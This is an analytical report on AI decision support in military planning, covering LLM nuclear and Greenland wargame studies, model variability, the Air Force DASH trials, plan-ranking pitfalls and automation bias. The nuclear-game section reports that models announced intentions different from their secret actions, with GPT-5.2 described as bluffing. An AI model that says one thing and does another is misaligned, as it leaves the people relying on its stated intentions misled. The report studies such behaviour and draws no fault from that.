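Differences between models can be much larger in longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each side wrote an assessment and a forecast, announced an intention, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

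The game scored actions on a scale where 450 is the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The table's win counts exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Typical peak of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 850 in both |
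| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 175 without a deadline, 900 with one |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Varied widely |

Although the three models had very different styles, none of them chose a concession in any game. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No people played the game, so there is no way to tell how often human leaders in the same position would have conceded.

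In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds, choosing from eight possible actions. Four of these, such as military posturing and economic pressure, counted as escalation. In the English-language games, Claude Opus 4.7 escalated in 8.4 per cent of its choices and Kimi K2.6 in 31.7 per cent. Despite such differences, all eight models escalated more when the wording of the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and the overall rate rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent.

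These figures need caution because a mock program that stood in for the models appears to have produced 317 of the 2,572 English games, and the origin of another 70 is uncertain. The number of observations suggests that the English results include all 387. The paper also reports that DeepSeek V3.2 repeated one five-step sequence in 32 of the 58 games in which the United States got its way peacefully. This repetition may not show a fixed habit, because only nine of the 58 games were in English, and the researchers' own check labels none of the Danish or Chinese games as real.

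### How much one model varies

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) reused the Taiwan crisis but let models answer in their own words. They asked five models for a recommended course of action, collected 20 answers at a time to the same prompt, and scored how much each pair differed, with 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. In a calibration test, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning produced 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in substance.

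The answers from all five models varied far more than differences in phrasing would explain, and some pairs recommended almost entirely different measures. GPT-4's answers varied most. Even at a temperature of 0, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than sampling did at higher temperatures.

This may not conflict with the strong convergence found for metaphors and one-word answers, because the tasks and metrics differ. A recommendation to a president can combine dozens of measures, so two answers can list different measures and still share an overall approach. A single score for the whole text cannot show whether answers differ in their overall approach or only in the measures they list. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also runs its scenarios repeatedly and shuffles the order of the answers. It cites a finding that some models recommend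 a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

Users can reduce this variation, sometimes without intending to. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to make a small Mistral model less aggressive in a 14-day game with eight countries. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut its average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33 and narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. The change therefore also made the model's behaviour easier to predict, although the experiment covers one model and ten runs per setting.

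### Comparing the spread among people

Few studies measure how much people vary on the same task. Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, gave military officers and models ten anonymised battles, but scored the quality of the reasoning, not its variety. Outside the military, *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) found that human participants varied more than models on a questionnaire about decisions.

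The most direct comparison uses Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) framed the game as an election. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and then played every other entrant. The last of three tournaments had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 models.

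The models' entries clustered around a few numbers. About 43 per cent of their allocations to a state ended in the digit 1, compared with 18.5 per cent of people's, probably because an even split gives each state 11. An even split is easy to beat, since a player who puts 12 trips in eight states and 4 in the ninth wins at least seven states.

People took all of the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, while the models won 4.37. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, still did well, averaging between 277 and 294 points compared with about 206 for all entries. People barely changed their entries when models joined the tournament, so their success is not evidence that they had learned the models' habits and exploited them.

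The studies measure different parts of the problem.

| Study | Within one model | Between models | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | Disagreement inside simulated teams | Yes, three models | Partly, through the choices of 48 teams |
| Solopova and colleagues | No | Yes, six models | No |
| Payne | Partly, with and without deadlines | Yes, three models | No |
| Adl and Williams | Partly, under different prompts | Yes, eight models | No |
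| Shrivastava and colleagues | Yes, 20 answers per prompt | Only in how much each model varies | No |
| Elbaum and Panter | Yes, ten runs per setting | No | No |
| Dagaev and colleagues | Combined with variation between models | Combined with variation within models | Yes, 207 entries |

### A game with two routes

A simple game shows why predictability matters. A brigade can attack along a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The attack succeeds if the road is unguarded and fails otherwise. If the brigade goes north with probability *p* and the defender guards the north with probability *q*, the chance of success is

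*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

If the defender picks a road at random, *q* is 0.5 and the result is 50 per cent whatever the brigade does. A defender who has learned the brigade's habit will guard the road that the brigade uses more often.

| Share of attacks in the north | Success against a random defender | Success against a defender who knows the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
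| 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A planner that attacks north 80 per cent of the time looks as good as any other until the opponent adapts. Tests against a scripted enemy, like the one in the COA-GPT experiments, cannot reveal this weakness. An even mix guarantees a 50 per cent chance of success, but only if the choice is random. A brigade that alternates between north and south also uses each road half the time, but a defender who notices the pattern will stop every attack.

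The defender does not need much evidence to detect the brigade's habit. If the brigade attacks north 80 per cent of the time, there is a 94 per cent chance that most of its first five attacks will go north.

The best mix changes if an attack is more likely to succeed on one road than the other. Suppose an attack on an unguarded road succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the north and 60 per cent in the south. Software that assumes the defender chooses a road at random rates the north at 45 per cent and the south at 30, so it always ranks the north first. A defender who knows this will guard the north, and the attack will always fail. The safest mix is to attack north only 40 per cent of the time, which guarantees a success rate of 36 per cent. The better road gets fewer attacks because the defender has more reason to guard it.

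Real opponents have to infer habits from a few battles on different ground, and a commander can reject the software's advice.

### Learned habits in the nuclear games

Payne's games contain something close to the two-route problem, because each model received a record of its opponent's earlier moves. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents described this pattern in their written assessments and escalated against GPT-5.2, which lost every one of these games.

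In games with a deadline, the same expectation harmed GPT-5.2's opponents. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 announced a much stronger action on turn 18 than it took. On turn 19, Gemini cited this habit of bluffing and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident mechanism escalated to all-out nuclear war. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three that had a deadline.

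These results show that a model can form expectations about another model's habits and act on them, and that those expectations can be wrong when conditions change. However, each pair of models played only a few games, and the scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Gemini's unpredictability did not bring it success. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it won 4 of its 12 games against the other models, the fewest of the three.

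### Many commands with one model

Headquarters can become more predictable when many of them use the same model, because an opponent can combine what it learns from each. Suppose ten brigades plan independently, and five favour the northern road while five favour the southern one. An opponent that counts their attacks will see an even split, which won't help it predict what a brigade it has never fought will do. If all ten follow a model that chooses the northern road 80 per cent of the time, the opponent can probably predict which road the last five brigades will take from the attacks of the first five.

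If the model is on public sale, an opponent might learn its preferences without watching any attacks, by giving it the same map and forces and counting how often it proposes each road. The opponent would not have the brigade's prompt or classified documents, and the variation Shrivastava and colleagues found suggests these could change the answer. But a strong preference might survive many different prompts, as models' preference for comparing time to a river does.

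There is evidence that American commands share software and that models show repeated tendencies in wargames. But none of the wargame studies tested whether these tendencies would survive editing by a staff, reach the battlefield and be clear enough for an enemy to detect, so that part of the argument is an inference. Officers trained on the same doctrine also share habits, so the question is how much more predictable a common model would make them. Adding a second model would reduce the risk only if its preferences were different.

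### Retraining on decisions the model influenced

Predictability could also grow over time if developers retrain a model on operations it helped to plan. Suppose 60 per cent of recorded attacks went north and staffs always follow the model. Planning software usually favours the more likely or higher-scoring answer, so the model may recommend north more than 60 per cent of the time, which would raise the share of northern attacks in the data used for retraining. That share would stay the same on average if the model recommended north exactly 60 per cent of the time.

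A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the two probabilities before rescaling them, which raises 60 per cent to 69. If developers then train the next version only on the new attacks and keep the same setting, it will recommend going north 84 per cent of the time, and the version after that will do so 96 per cent of the time. The process would be slower if developers kept older records in the training data or if staffs often chose the other road.

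The records would also lack information about plans that nobody tried. If almost every attack goes north, the model will have few examples to show that the southern road has improved. An officer looking at the data might conclude that experienced staffs prefer the northern road, when many of those staffs were following the software.

Retraining can also have the opposite effect. If the records include results and the enemy starts to guard the north, failed attacks there will lower the model's estimate for that road. The correction would come only after those losses and the next round of training. The wargame studies tested models as released, without retraining them on their own choices, so both effects are inferred from how training works.

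### Decoys in the Gobi Desert

The most detailed report of a military force exploiting an opponent's software comes from China. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a night exercise that the People's Liberation Army held at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force fired on what appeared to be the Red force's artillery and seemed to destroy it. When Blue began to move its guns, exercise control stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its firing units.

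The Red commander explained afterwards that the targets were decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units. They misled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and Blue's guns gave away their own positions by firing.

This is weak evidence about software. The account is second-hand, gives no date for the exercise and depends on the winning commander's explanation. It does not separate the software's errors from those of the officers who approved the strikes, and the exercise had no comparison with a Blue force that used no AI. Decoys also fooled human gunners long before such software existed. Talbert cites reports of similar exercises as a sign that opponents learn how automated systems set priorities, but acknowledges that the details are limited.

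The exercise also concerns how software identifies targets, which is a different weakness from proposing similar plans. Chinese military commentary described by Defense One comes closer to the problem of similar plans. It urges planners to manoeuvre in unexpected ways so that enemy algorithms trained on familiar patterns make mistakes. The same article reports that the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned China's own commanders in April 2025 that they could become dependent on such technology and amplify the biases in its training data. The newspaper recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers could practise recognising and overruling bad advice.

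## How thousands of candidate plans become a few on the screen

A headquarters is harder to predict when it can choose among several kinds of plan. The best evidence that software can widen this choice comes from three two-week trials that the U.S. Air Force held in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, programmers built tools for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight, and military crews tried the tools in simulated combat.

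### The DASH trials

| Sprint | Task for the software | Who built the tools | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the possible, permitted and desirable actions against something a crew has detected | Four companies and an Air Force team | Three times as many valid solutions, and decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Find the best available weapon system for a target | Six companies and an Air Force team | 30 times as many options as crews working alone |
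| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a whole course of action, including supporting forces | Six companies and an Air Force team | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian crews worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them, according to Henley's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice on the first scenario.

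The largest numbers came from DASH 2, where two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the program would have raised this above 90 per cent.

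In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, gives a smaller example from the same sprint. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all ten would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he describes one kind of mistake, which was choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud.

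The DASH 3 problems were more varied, and included protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift and finding new bases for aircraft from a damaged base. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and the software took less than one.

### What "viable" meant

According to War on the Rocks, a plan was viable if it could work within practical limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. This standard is close to the Army's feasibility test, so a plan could be viable without being good or different from the others.

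The 97 per cent figure is for one tool, whose developers did a lot of preparation. Everyone received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the best tool then put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described this work in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

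The people had to take in the original documents under deliberate time pressure and often forgot or misremembered details. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. A staff working on familiar problems would probably do better than 48 per cent.

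The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The best tool's success rate might therefore fall in conditions like those the software handled poorly in DASH 2. One participant called some of the output "about 80% solutions", and Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

Even with these qualifications, the human result is a strong argument for using software. Suppose a crew has time for three plans, and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable. The chance that at least two are viable is 47 per cent, so more than half the time the commander would have one workable plan or none, and no real choice. Ten plans, each with a 97 per cent chance of being viable, would almost always include several that could work.

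### Number and diversity

The plans on the screen give the commander a real choice only if they differ in approach. The Air Force compared speed, quantity and quality in DASH 2, but no published result from the 2025 sprints measures how much the plans differed. Henley writes that the software in DASH 3 gave operators "diverse strategies", but provides no figure.

The Air Force continued to count options in 2026. DefenseScoop reports in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that, after a larger experiment that May, Ohlund pointed to the potential to expand "the volume of viable options". Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that researchers in a later sprint tracked how crews carried out each step of the process. That account also gives no measure of the options' diversity.

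A few resources can be combined into many plans. One battle manager in DASH 2 said that striking a target may take an aircraft with a weapon, a second aircraft with another weapon, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Suppose a program can choose from five strike aircraft, three weapons, five intelligence aircraft and four data links. Choosing one of each gives 5 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 300 combinations. All 300 are plans to bomb the same target, and none involves jamming its radar, waiting for it to move or going around it.

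Ecologists have a formula that separates number from diversity, and it works for plans too:

*N* = 1 / Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>2</sup>

Here *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of plans that use approach *k*, and *N* is the effective number of approaches. If 270 of the 300 plans bomb the target, 15 jam its radar and 15 go around it, *N* is about 1.2. Three human plans that each take a different one of these approaches have an *N* of 3. The software's list contains all three approaches, but an officer who reads only part of it may miss two of them.

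There is some evidence that the DASH tools offered new approaches as well as new combinations. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, said that to investigate something he would automatically think to send an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that such software is valuable because it proposes systems an operator would not have considered.

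This did widen the options, although the evidence is one person's account. Part of the effect may have come from the scenario, which included other services' equipment and could have prompted new ideas even without software. Ohlund also expects software to find several directions from which a bomber could attack, each with its own risks and supporting forces. Whether these are different approaches depends on how much the direction of attack changes the rest of the plan.

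### How ranking fills the screen with one idea

A crew facing 20 problems an hour has three minutes for each, so it cannot read 300 solutions to every one. At ten seconds per solution, it would get through 18, or 6 per cent. The DASH 2 tools therefore ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation, often with reasons for the ranking.

Software can rank plans much as staffs do with their weighted tables, by combining each plan's ratings on several criteria into a single score:

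*S* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × *c*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the plan's rating on criterion *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a brigade has to keep an enemy column away from a port for two days. Its software rates hundreds of plans and shows the five it rates highest.

| Plan | Holds up the enemy (weight 0.5) | Preserves own forces (weight 0.3) | Ready quickly (weight 0.2) | Score |
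|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern attack at dawn | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | **0.91** |
| Northern attack, another battalion leading | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 | **0.90** |
| Northern attack after a longer barrage | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | **0.89** |
| Southern attack | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Delaying defence | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

A screen with room for three plans will show three versions of the northern attack. The commander will not see that the brigade could attack from the south or fall back slowly and make the enemy fight for each position.

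The scores are not accurate enough to justify this. Suppose the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then there is about a one in four chance that the southern attack is really better than the dawn attack in the north, and about a one in six chance that the delaying defence is.

The three northern attacks also share many risks. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the northern road is blocked, there is a 20 per cent chance that all three will fail for that reason. If the screen instead showed one plan of each kind, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of an equally serious problem, the chance that all three would fail from these problems would be less than 1 per cent.

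The commander would lose very little if the screen showed one plan of each kind. The dawn attack would still be at the top, and the versions of it that disappeared would have scored only 0.01 or 0.02 lower. Software can apply this rule when it selects plans.

### How weights, limits and averages remove options

The weights in the example favour holding up the enemy. Suppose the brigade is the last reserve in the region, so the commander cares more about keeping it intact. If 0.25 of the weight moves from holding up the enemy to preserving the force, the delaying defence scores 0.89 and ranks first, ahead of the best northern attack, which falls to 0.885. A staff that never changes the weights will not see this change in the ranking.

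No choice of weights can put the southern attack first, because the dawn attack in the north has a higher rating on every criterion. But none of the criteria measures surprise. If the enemy expects an attack from the north, the southern attack may well be the best plan. The software can account for this only if somebody adds a criterion for surprise or corrects the ratings.

Hard constraints, such as a minimum force ratio, are limits that every plan must meet. Programs usually apply them before ranking, so a plan that fails one gets no score. If each plan must leave the brigade with 20 per cent of its fuel and the southern attack would leave 19 per cent, the program deletes that plan, even though one more fuel truck would bring it within the limit. Claude noted after DASH 2 that some plans needed only a small addition to become viable.

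A commander can scroll down to a low-ranking plan but can't see one that the software has deleted. The software could instead list plans that narrowly fail, along with the limit each one breaks.

Averaging can hide a plan that is strong against one enemy move. Suppose the enemy will probably advance along the main road but might instead swing around the brigade's flank. The software scores each plan against both moves, then averages the scores, weighted by how likely each move is.

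| Plan | Against the main-road advance (80% likely) | Against the flank move (20% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best northern attack | 0.98 | 0.63 | **0.91** |
| Southern attack | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Delaying defence | 0.82 | **0.92** | 0.84 |

The northern attack has the best average of the three plans but the worst result against the flank move. The delaying defence does best against that move, and its average, now the lowest, becomes the highest once the probability of the flank move passes about 36 per cent. A model trained on a campaign without flank moves might never estimate a probability that high.

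Averaging a plan's results across enemy moves loses NATO's distinction between the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. A staff could keep that distinction by asking for the best plan against each enemy move as well as the best on average.

### When one tool supplies the next

Options can also disappear between programs. In May 2026, the Air Force connected the tools from its first three sprints in an experiment called MASH. In the sequence Henley (2026) describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one program recommends actions against a target, and another ranks the capabilities that could carry out each action. The last program builds a course of action around each ranked pair of action and capability by adding the support it needs.

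Suppose armed boats are approaching a disabled ship, and the program that recommends actions lists only ways to sink the boats. The ranking program will then compare missiles and guns, and the final program will add tankers and escorts. No later step can restore the option of jamming the boats' communications or towing the ship away. An unusual approach will reach the commander only 34 per cent of the time if each of three programs independently keeps it 70 per cent of the time.

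How many options are lost depends on how many entries each program passes on. In MASH, the last program repeats its work for each pair down the list, so it can build plans around low-ranking pairs as well as the top one. Ohlund said he wanted computers to consider "every possible multi-domain effect" and give the right commander a better menu of decisions. Whether they do will depend on how long the lists are and whether lower-ranking approaches stay on the menu.

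### The triage trap

Talbert calls this kind of problem the triage trap, a pattern in which software determines which options reach the commander's judgement at all. Just as medical triage sorts patients by urgency before a doctor treats them, software in a headquarters can sort options before a commander sees them.

The triage trap differs from automation bias, which is giving a machine's output more weight than the other visible evidence warrants. A brigade commander shows automation bias if he or she sees a northern attack, a southern attack and a delaying defence, and picks the northern attack only because it has the highest score. In the triage trap, the screen shows only three northern attacks, without the southern attack or the delaying defence.

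Training officers to be sceptical of software can reduce automation bias, but it will not help much in the triage trap. A commander who distrusts the plan scored 0.91 will turn to the one scored 0.90, which attacks from the same direction. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must display competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

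He thinks the trap is more institutional than technical. If a headquarters rewards speed, its officers have little reason to ask what the software left out. He calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

In practice, the line between the two problems is less clear. The southern attack may be on the second page of results, where an officer would find it given an hour but not given one minute. Talbert allows for this by including options that are present in name only. A headquarters could investigate by recording how often its officers look beyond the first page and how often they choose an option from a later one.

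### Reported Israeli targeting systems

Talbert's main present-day example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly proposes people as targets. He cites press reports that operators spent little time reviewing its proposals, and suggests that other targets, or the option not to strike, may never have reached the operators. He calls the reports politically contested and writes that his argument does not depend on them. The Israeli military has disputed the reports and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

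Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, review what was known by September 2024 about Lavender and two other reported Israeli systems, Gospel and Where's Daddy. They warn that it is often hard to establish which technologies such systems contain, and that without privileged access it is also hard to identify the part a system played in a particular use of force. They treat their cases as signs of a trend, not as a definitive description.

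Even if the reports of brief reviews are accurate, they are not clear evidence of the triage trap. A reviewer who spends very little time on a target may be overlooking contrary evidence already on the screen, which would be automation bias. To demonstrate the triage trap, an investigator would need the system's records to identify the options the software left out and show that reviewers had no practical way to find them.

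### How the choice on the screen affects legal judgement

Commanders also base legal decisions on the options they see. The rule of proportionality in international humanitarian law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm, which often means considering another time, place or method of attack.

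In a doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), legal scholar Taylor Woodcock examines how software affects these judgements. Woodcock asks how machine learning affects the way people apply the law, while lawyers typically ask whether a new military technology complies with it.

She uses the idea of choice architecture, the way the presentation of options influences what people choose. Organ donation is a civilian example. Skolnik notes in *The Choice Architecture of Criminal Justice* (2026) that donation rates are significantly higher in countries that enrol people automatically than in countries where people have to sign up.

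A targeting screen can influence a commander in a similar way. Suppose it shows three ways to bomb a vehicle in a town, with expected civilian deaths of 12, 10 and 8. The last option looks careful by comparison. If the screen also showed the option of waiting until the vehicle reached open country, with expected deaths of 1, the commander would have to ask whether bombing the town was necessary. The law and the vehicle's military importance are the same in both cases, but the commander with the shorter list has less reason to think about precautions.

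The order of a list also matters. The University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026) gives an example of possible bias in which software is more likely to identify a middle-aged man walking down a road as a target than a woman on the same road. If the screen ranks people by how likely the software rates them to be targets, the reviewer will look at the man first, and may ask whether an attack on him would be lawful before asking whether he is a fighter, which should be the first question.

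The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) cites Woodcock's earlier conclusion that decision support systems could not make the judgements that proportionality requires. Those judgements depend on context and values, which a program would have to turn into numbers. Woodcock's conclusion is a legal argument, not an experimental result. An experiment could give military lawyers the same case with different lists of options and compare their conclusions. Researchers have studied a related effect, anchoring, in experiments on how people respond to a first suggestion.

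### Every staff filters

A commander without software also sees only a few plans. War on the Rocks points out that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information a headquarters receives. It adds that, according to the Army, commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because staffs give them raw data instead of analysis. Showing a commander every option could make this problem worse.

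Time pressure narrows human planning even further. The people in Claude's example produced three courses of action in 16 minutes and may not have thought of many others. A commander can't consider a plan that no one thought of, just as they can't consider one that software deleted. If the software considers 300 plans and shows three good ones, the commander could still be better off than with three from a hurried crew.

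The triage trap is older than AI, which is a good reply to any claim that software takes away a full set of options commanders used to have. Software could even make the trap easier to escape, because a program can store every plan it rejects, along with the reason, while a tired officer may forget an idea from the start of the night.

Software still warrants different treatment for several reasons. A commander can ask a staff officer what else the staff considered and get an answer that goes beyond a fixed list of criteria. Headquarters that share a program and its weights will also tend to lose the same options. And three plans chosen from a list of 300 can seem to reflect a thorough search even if nearly all 300 follow one approach.

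### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair trial would give the same problems to experienced staffs working alone, staffs working with software, and software working alone. All three would receive the same cleaned-up data, and some of the problems would be ones that staffs know well. Each staff would work both with and without software, in random order, so that practice did not favour either condition.

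Before the trial, the organisers would define what counts as a difference between two plans, such as the main effort, the direction of attack, the timing or the type of action. Officers who did not know where each plan came from would then judge whether it was viable and group the plans by approach. The organisers would count the viable approaches only among the three plans that reached the commander, because a list of 300 would have an unfair advantage over a list of three simply because it is longer.

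They would also count the approaches in everything each group produced or considered. Suppose the software generates plans with five viable approaches but shows one, while a human staff thinks of three and shows two. The software is better than the staff at finding options but worse at presenting them, and changing how it ranks plans might be enough to fix the presentation. If the software generates only one approach, changing the ranking cannot help.

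A wider range of plans would also have to be useful to the commander. Testers could run each plan against several enemy responses, including those of an opponent who has studied earlier plans, to see whether the additional approaches ever produce a better outcome. Ohlund has said that future experiments will give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would suit this trial because more than one approach could be right.

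## What staffs do with a machine's first suggestion

A machine's suggested plan can influence people even if they reject it, because they may write their own plan with it in mind. Psychologists describe anchoring and automation bias as two ways a suggestion can have too much influence. Both concern plans that people can see, unlike the triage trap, which concerns options they are never shown.

### Anchoring and automation bias

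Anchoring is the tendency of people's later judgements to stay close to the first suggestion they see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 by spinning a numbered wheel in front of people and then asking them to estimate an unrelated quantity. The estimates moved towards the number on the wheel. A commander's opening remark can anchor a staff just as a machine's suggestion can.

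Automation bias depends on the source being a machine. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss something because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission).

Suppose the software at the river proposes attacking over the southern bridge at dawn. The staff rejects this as too obvious, then spends the night planning an attack over the same bridge at noon. That may be anchoring, but it isn't automation bias, because nobody deferred to the machine. Now suppose an officer has already decided to cross at the ford when the software proposes the bridge, and a drone photograph shows that the bridge has collapsed. If the officer approves the bridge plan anyway, that is automation bias, but the software did not supply the anchor because the officer had the ford in mind first.

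Researchers often measure the pull of a suggestion as the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

*I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If an officer expects the crossing to take 6 hours, the software says 10 and the officer settles on 8, *w* is (8 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.5. Averaging like this is usually sensible when the two estimates are independent and of similar quality, but people tend to move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. The problem is that people may give bad advice almost as much weight as good advice.

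It also matters whether officers study the map before or after they open the planning tool. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 290 people saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. Those who saw the number first gave estimates closer to it. If the right answer were 100 and the number shown were 200, the average results would correspond to estimates of about 149 when the number came first and 132 when it came last.

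### What a deadline changes

Experimental results are mixed on whether time pressure strengthens both effects. There is good reason to expect it to, because people need time to move away from an anchor and to look for evidence against a recommendation they doubt. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people anchored more on AI advice when they had less time. Other studies found that time pressure had no effect on anchoring, or that it reduced reliance on automation.

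*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured the two biases separately in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
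|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight of the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct answers changed to wrong ones that matched the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average, and it helped most when time was short. The deadline also made them give more weight to its estimates. The deadline did not change how often the AI led them from a right answer to a wrong one, but those errors were larger under the deadline. The difference in error size is uncertain because there were only 19 cases in each condition.

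The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some experts may have changed their answers simply because they looked a second time. The weights are also hard to interpret because the AI and the experts were estimating the same true percentage. The experts' second estimates would have tended to agree with the AI's estimate even if they had never seen it. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, which is encouraging for staffs with experienced officers.

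Planning tools can relieve time pressure or add to it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, COA-GPT should cut planning from days or hours to seconds. A headquarters could use the time saved to check the plan and develop alternatives. If it decided sooner instead, its officers would have very little time to question the finished plan.

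### The War College game of 18 July 2025

One military example comes from a wargame about the Pacific, played at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025. The players were students on a course for staff of theatre armies, the Army's regional headquarters. One team had access to Donovan, the system that ran GPT-4o in the exercise about a Chinese cyberattack. After earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start.

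According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team asked Donovan to propose solutions as soon as the rules allowed. It returned a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team built on this plan, and about thirty minutes into play the members realised they lacked the resources to carry it out. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

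Both biases may have affected the team. For the first thirty minutes, it worked within the plan it had seen first, which fits anchoring. The reply is a clearer sign of automation bias because it came after the flaw was known.

The resource error should not have been a surprise. The U.S. Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* describes a week-long game in late May 2025 in which Donovan could not do the calculations that military planning requires. It could write a fluent plan without adding up the resources the plan would use. Software that checked the totals might have caught this particular mistake before the team saw the plan.

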